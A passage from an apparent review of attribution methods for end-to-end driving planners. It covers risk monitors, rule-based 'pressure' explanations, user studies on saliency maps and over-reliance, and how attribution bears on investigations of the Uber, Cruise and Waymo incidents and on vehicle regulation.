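The two-stage search takes 174 to 1,270 seconds per sample because it runs the planner so many times. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about 2.4 kilometres before the fastest of these warnings arrived. Yang and colleagues accept that the method can't monitor a vehicle in real time and suggest that gradient-based attribution might be fast enough.

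A team that includes some of the same researchers later computed a warning score directly from the planner's internal features for other road users, the vehicle itself and the map instead (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026, *SRP*). The score is a linear readout trained on recorded failures. In closed-loop simulations, it predicted collisions, traffic-light violations and other failures within the next two seconds with AUROCs of 0.833 to 0.868 on three planners. It added only 0.2% to 2.7% to the planners' running time.

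Both studies tested UniAD, with an AUROC of 0.868 for the readout and 0.770 for the attribution statistics. But the studies defined failure differently and used different data. Liang and colleagues did not compare the methods directly, and they state that their scores are not causal explanations.

One simpler baseline measures only how much the vehicle's recent plans and controls have changed. With alarm thresholds fixed in advance, it warned of 60% of failures on the planner DriveTransformer, compared with 44% for the readout, at similar false-alarm rates. The readout did better on the other two planners.

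### Pressures from driving rules

*Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that outputs a kind of attribution with every trajectory, linking it to driving rules instead of parts of the image. The Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a trajectory. Training also penalizes it for breaking any of six rules, which cover collisions, lane boundaries, the speed limit, physically feasible motion, comfort and progress along the route.

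Each rule $i$ has a cost $J_i(X, S)$, a formula that measures how badly the trajectory $X$ breaks the rule in scene $S$. The "pressure" of the rule is the typical size of the cost's slope with respect to the $D$ numbers that make up the trajectory:

$$g_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\,\big\lVert \nabla_X J_i(X,S) \big\rVert_2^2}$$

A large value means a small change to the trajectory would reduce the cost a lot. Ye and colleagues rescale the six values to make them comparable and take logarithms to compress extreme ones.

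Calculating the pressures exactly raised the planning time from 251 to 465 milliseconds. When a small additional network estimated them from the planner's internal features instead, planning took 246 milliseconds. The 5-millisecond difference from the original time is noise, since the times varied by more than 30 milliseconds, but any delay the network adds is too small to notice. The estimates are only moderately accurate. Their rank correlation with the exact pressures was 0.54 to 0.57, and both gave the same strongest rule in 71% to 72% of frames.

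Ye and colleagues then let the planner drive in simulation and checked whether each estimated pressure rose and fell with the corresponding risk over the next two seconds for collisions, or eight seconds for the other rules. The last column below shows how much more common risky frames were among the 10% of frames with the highest pressure than among all frames of the same drive.

| Pressure | Later risk | Share of frames at risk | Rank correlation | Increase in top tenth |
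|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact | 2.4% | 0.160 | 1.60 times |
| Collision | Short time to collision | 4.1% | 0.158 | 1.61 times |
| Lane | Too close to or over the boundary | 49.3% | 0.234 | 1.34 times |
| Speed | Over the limit | 6.9% | 0.297 | 1.90 times |
| Feasible motion | Extreme acceleration or curvature | 0.01% | 0.159 | None found |
| Comfort | Jerky motion | 0.1% | 0.122 | 1.75 times |
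| Progress | Too little progress | 47.1% | 0.316 | 1.63 times |

Shuffling the pressures within each drive reduced the correlations almost to zero, so the pressures carry some information about when a risk will arise. The correlations are weak, though, and lower for collisions than for lanes, speed or progress. The figures for comfort and feasible motion are based on very few events.

The area under the precision–recall curve, 0.514, makes the collision result look much better than it is, and the 1.6-fold increase is a better guide. Ye and colleagues compare the area with what random guessing would score across all frames, 2.4%, which is the share of frames that precede a collision. But they calculate the area separately for each eligible drive and then average. The eligible drives presumably all contain a collision, since a drive without one has nothing to detect, so guessing would score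 well above 2.4% in them.

### What a rule pressure explains

Ye and colleagues present the pressures as explanations of which rules drive the trajectory. The formula does not support this reading, because it contains the trajectory and the scene but not the network. If a different planner, or a person with a pencil, had drawn the same trajectory in the same scene, the exact pressures would be identical. Connecting a rule to the planner $P$ and its input $x$ would require another factor:

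$$\left(\frac{\partial P}{\partial x}\right)^{T} \nabla_X J_i$$

The first factor describes how the trajectory changes with the input. The second describes how the rule's cost changes with the trajectory, and the pressure uses only this second factor.

As a result, a rule can determine a plan and have almost no pressure. Suppose a planner would go faster without the speed rule, but the rule keeps it one metre per second below the limit. The slope of the speed cost at each point on the trajectory is then less than a billionth, compared with about 2 at one metre per second above the limit. The pressure is high when the trajectory breaks the rule and close to zero when it stays well within the limit. Likewise, a trajectory that swerves well clear of a pedestrian has little collision pressure, although avoiding a collision was the reason for the swerve. A planner that ignored the pedestrian and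 drove straight at him would have a very high collision pressure.

The pressures are therefore better understood as a description of the finished plan, much like a list of the rules it breaks or nearly breaks. They are linked with later risk because the vehicle follows its plans, so a plan that passes too close to a parked car tends to bring the vehicle too close to that car. Such a list can be a useful warning, and an engineer could compute it for any planner.

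Retraining provides better evidence that the rules influence this planner. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned one version with the rule costs and another without them. On a set of difficult scenarios, the collision score was 92.1 with the rules and 88.4 without them (higher is safer). This shows that the rules changed the planner's driving in general, but not which rule shaped a particular trajectory.

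They leave intervention tests to future work. One such test would take frames where a single car accounts for most of the collision pressure, delete that car from the input, and rerun the planner with the same random noise. If the trajectory stays the same, the planner was not responding to the car, however high the pressure was.

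## What people learn from heatmaps and driving explanations

The risk monitors described above reduce an attribution to a few numbers, so nobody has to look at the heatmap. But passengers, engineers and investigators use explanations directly, and even a faithful one may be too complicated for them to learn anything from it.

Some user studies measure whether participants trust a system or like its explanations, as in the study by Cohen and colleagues described earlier. Others test participants on a task with a right answer, such as predicting the network's output or spotting its mistakes, and compare those who saw explanations with those who did not. Only the second kind of study shows whether an explanation lets people do something they could not do without it.

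### Predicting the network's output

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, and half the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is less than one photograph in 14 and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The heatmaps accounted for about 6% of the variation in participants' scores.

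The maps changed what people noticed. When participants listed what the network responded to, 84% of the features they named with maps were visible parts of the scene, such as legs or outlines, compared with 55% without maps. But this hardly helped them anticipate errors. Participants expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%. It reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, well above the average with maps. Participants could have learned this strategy from the examples, since the network reported the animal in 9 of every 12.

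Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 online participants, of whom they analysed about 720 after screening. Participants studied images together with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for new images without any maps. There were three tasks:

- *Husky or wolf*: the network relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal.
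- *Leaves*: the network separated two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart.
- *Foxes*: the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over three rounds for some of the eight groups in each task. Guessing would score 50%.

| Seen during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
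| Map of eye-catching areas, ignoring the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on huskies and wolves is large, and people evidently learned a rule they could apply to new images. The type of map accounted for about 9% of the variation in that task and 4% in the one on leaves. No map made a reliable difference for foxes.

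The success with huskies seems to conflict with the experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues described earlier, in which explanations did not help people find a shortcut they had not been told about. Snow may be an easy shortcut to recognise. Colin and colleagues also chose images so that the network was wrong on half of them, which gave participants many errors to learn from. An engineer looking for an unknown fault in a planner that rarely fails would have fewer errors to work with.

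Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on foxes because a heatmap shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Both species have ears, and a bright patch on the ears doesn't show which ear shape the network associates with which species. They found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, although three tasks are too few to establish the pattern. Similarly, a planner's heatmap may highlight both a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and one about to step out, without showing whether the planner distinguishes them by posture, movement or distance from the road.

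### Over-reliance

People over-rely on a system when they accept answers they should have rejected. A heatmap that highlights a sensible object can make this more likely, because people tend to infer that the answer is right.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested what people learn from explanations of a network's predictions, in 19 studies with 950 online participants. In one study, participants saw bird photographs with a Grad-CAM map for the network's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell them apart. The study had no group without maps, because it hid the birds' names and such a group would have had no basis for judging. It therefore can't establish that the maps caused participants to accept wrong predictions, since they may have assumed that the network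 was usually right.

In another study, participants chose between four possible classes, each shown with its own Grad-CAM map. They picked the correct class 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about as often as by guessing. When asked instead which class the network had chosen, they answered correctly in 53.6% of the cases where the network was wrong. Participants therefore learned something from the maps about the network's choice, but nothing useful about whether it was mistaken. This is reasonable for an explanation of the network, since a faithful map of a wrong prediction shows the evidence that led to it, but people can be misled if they treat that evidence as a reason to believe the prediction.

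Participants still valued the explanations. For high-risk uses, illustrated by scene understanding for autonomous driving, they required an average of 10.9% more accuracy before they would choose a model without explanations over one with them.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

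Studies with a no-map group provide better evidence that maps can cause over-reliance. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. In several, maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one medical study, the maps led experts to diagnose disease in images of healthy patients.

Saliency maps have also helped people in some studies. Müller found that in tasks about the AI itself, such as predicting its accuracy, maps usually helped more when the AI was wrong. In tasks about the image, such as diagnosing a disease, they helped only when the AI was right. In two experiments by Adebayo and others, maps also made people less willing to recommend biased models. Müller counts these results as benefits, but Adebayo and others considered the maps of limited value because participants did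 not fully reject the biased models.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared showing people maps with showing them none. In at least one condition, 55% of these 47 found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect (a study could count in all three groups). The 55% may be too favourable, because about half of the publications proposed a new method and added a user study to it, and only 53% of the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

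Whether greater agreement with a network helps or harms people's judgement depends on how often the network is right. Suppose maps raise the share of a network's answers that people accept from 60% to 70%, whether the answers are right or wrong. If the network is right nine times out of ten, the share of correct judgements rises from 58% to 66%. If people see only the network's failures, it falls from 40% to 30%. An experiment on ordinary images could therefore find that maps help, even if the same maps would mislead someone reviewing failures.

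### How accurate a map has to be

Colin and colleagues found no clear positive link between a method's deletion score and how much it helped people, and perhaps a slightly negative one. But deletion scores are an uncertain measure of faithfulness, and the methods' maps also look different from one another. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by making artificial heatmaps whose accuracy they could set exactly.

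Baer and colleagues showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each curve contained either an added peak or an added valley, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size, and this feature alone determined the class. A heatmap highlighted the feature, but for three of the four groups the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of it. After practicing on 20 curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

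| Overlap with the true feature | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Many people scored close to chance even with perfect heatmaps. With 70% overlap, nobody scored above 75%, and the average score was 0.76 standard deviations lower than in the group with perfect heatmaps. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive.

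People's sense of understanding fell much less than their ability to predict. More than a third of participants with the least accurate maps still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted hardly better than chance. People's ratings of the explanations were only weakly related to how well they predicted, except when the maps were perfect. Engineers could therefore tell a developer that a heatmap helped them understand a planner even if they had learned nothing from it.

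All the groups had heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether an inaccurate map is worse than none. Colin and colleagues' test of a map that ignored the network provides only weak evidence, since people did 3 to 4 points worse with it than without a map in two tasks and slightly better in the third. The curves also contained no familiar objects. In a street scene, people might assume that a slightly misplaced highlight refers to the nearest cyclist. This would help if the planner did respond to the cyclist, but would make the error harder to notice if it didn't.

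### Sentences for passengers

Passengers are unlikely to study heatmaps, and some driving research explains the vehicle's decisions to them in sentences instead. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CEMA, a method that finds the causes of a manoeuvre by simulating alternatives. If a passenger asks why the vehicle changed lanes, CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed from there. It then looks for what distinguishes the simulations in which the vehicle changes lanes from those in which it doesn't.

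For the vehicle's own aims, such as a short journey time, CEMA compares the average value $r_k$ of each aim in the two sets of simulations:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[r_k\,|\,y=1] - \mathbb{E}[r_k\,|\,y=0]$$

To explain the influence of other vehicles, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the manoeuvre from simple facts, such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us", and ranks the facts by their weights. A program then turns the highest-ranked causes into sentences. In one example, the vehicle changes lanes to reach its destination sooner, because the car ahead is slowing down to turn right.

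CEMA's weights are a kind of attribution, but they come from simulated traffic instead of the pixels of one image. Gyevnar and colleagues applied CEMA to a planner that searches through manoeuvres and scores them against explicit aims. An end-to-end model has no explicit aims, so only the part of CEMA about other vehicles would carry over directly, and only with a simulator in which the model could drive.

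In CEMA's user study, 54 people watched animations of four driving scenarios and explained the vehicle's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's sentences and the best human ones on a five-point scale, and the average rating was about 3.3. CEMA's sentences scored 0.16 points higher than the human ones overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. When participants couldn't see which sentences were CEMA's, the difference was 0.22 points and statistically significant.

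Half the participants answered questions about their trust in autonomous vehicles before reading the explanations and half afterwards. Those who answered afterwards reported slightly more trust, by 0.11 points (standard error 0.05). They had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the increase can't be credited to CEMA alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted the vehicles more, but they may have been more favourable to the technology from the start.

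The study tested sentences, not heatmaps or the weights themselves. It measured ratings and trust, but not whether participants could predict what the vehicle would do next. The scenarios also showed manoeuvres that had a good reason, so the study can't show whether people would notice a bad decision that came with a convincing explanation. Some participants said they would have preferred more cautious driving. If an explanation leads such people to accept a risky manoeuvre, higher trust isn't necessarily an improvement.

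It is also uncertain how much detail passengers need. Gyevnar and colleagues cite a driving study in which explanations that named only high-level manoeuvres, such as a lane change or a turn, had little effect on drivers' trust. They conclude that passengers need finer detail, such as relative positions or acceleration. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) expect passengers to prefer simple explanations and developers to want technical ones. They also warn that too much trust can lead people to use a vehicle beyond its limits, while too little can stop them from using it.

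A follow-up by some of the same researchers comes closer to measuring understanding. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a language model queries a driving simulator, for example by removing a vehicle, and uses the results to explain a vehicle's behaviour. The evaluation checks whether another language model can read the explanation and predict that vehicle's destination and next action. For four of the five language models tested, the method improved destination predictions by 23%. Because the reader was a language model, the result doesn't show that passengers would learn as much.

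### Engineers and other experts

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, but the people who would use attributions to hold a manufacturer to account are mainly engineers, safety assessors and investigators. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, only six recruited experts in the subject of the images and only four recruited AI experts. The specialist material consisted of medical images, sonar images and chess positions, not road scenes.

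Saliency maps usually did not help doctors classify medical images, and they did not make experts more accurate at identifying mines in sonar images. But these specialists were judging the images, whereas an engineer examining a planner wants to understand the network.

AI developers are closer to that situation, and in interviews they were more positive. They said heatmaps helped them form and test ideas about what a network relied on, and notice when it responded to something unreasonable. But the interviews don't measure how many faults the developers would have found without heatmaps. Some developers also stopped looking for other faults after finding an apparent one in a few examples, even though it was unclear whether that fault affected the rest of the data.

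*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) states that researchers had not yet thoroughly explored whether explanations make end-to-end driving safer. An experiment with safety engineers could address part of this question. Researchers could plant known faults in some copies of a planner, give half the engineers heatmaps and the other half only the recordings and a simulator, and count the faults each group found and the false alarms it raised. They could also include some plausible heatmaps computed from a different network to measure how often the engineers trusted an explanation unrelated to the planner.

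## What attribution can contribute to accountability after a crash

After a crash, an investigator has to find out what the vehicle's software did, a regulator has to decide whether similar vehicles are safe, and a court may have to decide who pays. An attribution helps with only some of the questions they have to answer:

| Question | What an attribution could add | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
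| What did the system detect? | Clues to why a network missed or mislabelled an object | Sensor recordings and logs of detections, labels and tracks |
| Which input changed its decision? | A ranked list of candidates | Reruns with each candidate changed, and control edits for comparison |
| Would it do so again? | Ideas about which conditions to vary | Many replayed or simulated variants, using the software now on the road |
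| Could the developer have known? | A warning, if the developer computed one before the crash | Test results, earlier incidents, design documents, internal messages |
| Who is responsible? | Almost nothing | The law, and the conduct of drivers, operators and managers |

Only a few published investigations show how people answer these questions in practice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the US. In April 2026, its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed cases (a 2017 shuttle collision in Las Vegas and a 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona) and two open ones. The most detailed published account of a later crash comes from a review commissioned by the company involved.

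### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, far from any pedestrian crossing. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with one operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs how the software labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

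| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
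| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It assigned a bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal of travelling along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly restarted its prediction for a woman who had been walking steadily across the road. It assigned no goal to unknown objects or to pedestrians away from a crossing.

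By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian, and avoiding her would have taken harder or more sudden braking than Uber's limits allowed. The software then held back any braking for one second, during which the car travelled nearly 19 metres. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, the car still could not avoid a collision within the limits, so the software only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked afterwards.

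Uber gave the investigators the logged labels, predicted paths and planned actions, and played back the sensor data for them. The NTSB compared the car's recorded motion with data from Volvo's control modules and found that the two matched. The investigators also used camera footage, the operator's phone records and Uber's account of its design rules. The automation report contains no saliency maps or Shapley values.

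An attribution might have shown why the label kept changing, for instance whether the bicycle's frame made the laser returns look like a vehicle. That would have helped engineers improve the classifier. But "bicycle" was a reasonable label for a woman pushing one, and the system still predicted the wrong path for her. The car failed to brake in time mainly because of rules that people had written and could read. An attribution of the planned braking 2.5 seconds before impact would probably have given the woman almost no share, which is correct but adds nothing to the log. It also would not have revealed the discarded positions.

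Uber reran the crash data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's past positions after its label changed and no longer delayed emergency braking. The new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. However, it also differed from the old version in several other ways, so the rerun doesn't show which change was enough. Restoring the old rules one at a time would have shown that.

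Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have responded across 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Running 20 variants was still useful because a difference of a fraction of a second can change the outcome of a single rerun.

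NTSB's findings on responsibility are mostly about people, and no explanation of a neural network could have replaced the evidence behind them. The operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she looked away for five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the footage of the remaining one. It had also not adequately managed the risks from known limitations of its software, including how it handled people crossing the road outside crosswalks.

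### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then set off again and dragged her about six metres. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

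Exponent found that the Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian correctly as she walked across its lane and into the Nissan's. Cruise's software used a deep-learning model to predict the paths of other road users, and the planner checked whether any of those paths would conflict with the car's own. The planner did not check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide, although their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the software sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. The car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it reached her.

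The dragging had a different cause. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for collision detection detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore treated the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over into the outermost lane, instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but because the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, the software did not accept the position as a place to stop and drove on.

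The software also repeatedly lost its classification of the pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this did not affect the car's actions after the collision, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. A heatmap showing why the classification failed would have explained that fault, but not why the car pulled over.

Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise reviewing the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in Webviz, the company's visualisation tool. They also used software diagrams, the rules for responding to collisions, maintenance records, video and interviews. They list crash reconstruction and research on human reaction times among their methods but do not mention attribution, though the redactions may hide some of the work.

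Attribution could have helped in at least two ways. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side throughout the dragging, and the software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. If Exponent had drawn a box around her legs, D-RISE could have suggested which parts of the image kept the detector's score low. A Shapley calculation could have checked whether the prediction model accounted for the oncoming traffic that made the pedestrian stop in the Nissan's lane. To confirm either result, Exponent would then have had to edit those inputs and rerun the networks.

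Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the same reports to argue that the car had driven badly before anyone was hurt. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because the prediction model predicted she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary care for a pedestrian in a crossing. Koopman also argues that the car could have stopped. Exponent had calculated that a brake request 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact entirely. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, more than two seconds earlier.

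Exponent's analysis of human drivers was better supported. It assumed that they need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least another 1.1 seconds to brake. The minimum total of 3.1 seconds is slightly more than the 2.9 seconds available. Whether the car performed acceptably therefore depends partly on whether it should match a typical driver or do what its sensors and computers make possible. People have to choose that standard, so an attribution can't settle the question.

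Cruise got into the most trouble for what it told the authorities. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met with officials on 3 October. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a failing internet connection, but mostly did not mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgement but no proof that anyone meant to deceive the regulators.

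The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Whoever commissions an investigation can influence which questions it covers. Similarly, a manufacturer that supplied an attribution could choose the output to explain, the method and the baseline.

### School buses and a school run, 2025–2026

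In September 2025, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. A media report prompted the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an inquiry, as described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

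A month later, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had already passed the bus while the car waited.

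A heatmap of the car's camera images at the moment it set off would omit the assistant's answer, which is the input that most plausibly led the car to move. A Shapley calculation could include the answer as an input, alongside the bus, its lights and the cars that had driven past. But rerunning the software with "Yes" in place of "No" would be simpler and would test the answer's effect directly. Attribution might be more useful for investigating why the car had needed help with a bus that had flashing red lights.

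The update did not end the problem. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the affected vehicles. In November 2026, NHTSA therefore opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Incidents on the road have shown that the behaviour could recur, but not why. Waymo could replay the recorded encounters on the old and new software to see which ones the update changed, and it could vary the position of the bus and the assistant's answer.

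The other open case is about speed near a school. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road between stopped vehicles. The child reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) bases its preliminary account on video from a school security camera and the car's own cameras. The car braked before it hit the child, so the harder question is whether it should already have been going slower. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

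Attribution is useful here because no single logged event answers the question. An attribution of the planned speed in the seconds before the child appeared could show whether the crossing guard or the parked vehicles seemed to lower it. Engineers could then remove each in a simulator and measure the change in speed. If the speed stayed at 17 miles per hour with or without the guard, the planner was not slowing the car for the guard, even if the heatmap highlighted the guard.

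### What laws and standards require

None of the main laws on automated driving requires a manufacturer to use attribution to explain an individual driving decision. They rely instead on recorded data, crash reports and advance evidence of safety. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The table describes each instrument as first adopted, and later amendments may differ in detail.

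| Instrument | Explanation of single driving decisions | Recorded data | Safety case or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Not directly for type-approved vehicles | Not directly for type-approved vehicles |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No | Yes | Yes, an audit of the safety concept |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No | Yes, through regulations and authorisation conditions | A safety test, with details left to regulations |
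| US Standing General Order 2021-01 | No | Crash reports | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | No | As evidence for the safety argument | Yes |
| IEEE 7001 (voluntary) | Yes, at its higher levels for users | Yes, for investigators | Information for certifiers |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI, but an injured pedestrian can't use it to find out why a car did not brake. The right applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Annex III, which lists these systems, does not include the software that drives a car. It does include safety components for managing road traffic, as part of critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes that category.

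The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs (Article 12) and to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output (Article 13). Article 2(2) exempts cars from most of the Act because they fall under older type-approval law, which requires an authority to certify a car model before the manufacturer can sell it. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The EU's General Safety Regulation already requires event data recorders in automated vehicles.

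The EU's new Product Liability Directive may matter more to an injured person. It covers products that manufacturers put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption, and a heatmap centred on the pedestrian could look like good evidence that the software had taken her into account. The court would therefore need a way to test the heatmap.

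UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. The car must record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It must also be possible to identify the software version in use at the time. This information is enough to establish whether the person or the system was driving, but not to rerun the system, because the record need not include sensor data. A broader UN regulation for automated driving, which reached its final drafting stage in January 2026, adds requirements for a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use.

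In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act makes a company legally responsible for how its authorised vehicles drive, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. Companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information or give false information. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to improve safety rather than assign blame. When it became law in 2024, most of its provisions still needed detailed regulations, and the government later planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

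NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report the facts of certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision under the order five days after it happened. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports on the San Francisco crash had omitted that its car dragged a pedestrian. The US has no federal requirement for a safety case. After the Tempe crash, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary, and that NHTSA evaluate them.

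ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a voluntary standard on the safety of AI in road vehicles, calls for developers to provide an argument that the AI is safe, supported by evidence about training data, testing and operation. An attribution could be part of that evidence, but the developer would have to show what it establishes.

IEEE 7001 (2021) comes closest to requiring explanations. It defines levels of transparency for groups including users, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. At the middle levels for users, a system must explain its most recent action on request, and at a higher level it must answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations. The standard doesn't prescribe attribution, and rerunning the planner in a simulator would answer hypothetical questions more reliably than attribution would.

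### Attribution in audits

Auditors check a system against requirements, often before anything has gone wrong. The case for attribution is stronger in audits than in crash investigations, because auditors need to find faults they don't yet suspect. A fleet records far more driving than people can watch, and attributions can help auditors choose what to review. Attributions can also reveal faults that accuracy scores don't show. The clearest driving example is the Shapley test by Tang and colleagues, which showed that a trajectory predictor was using information from the future.

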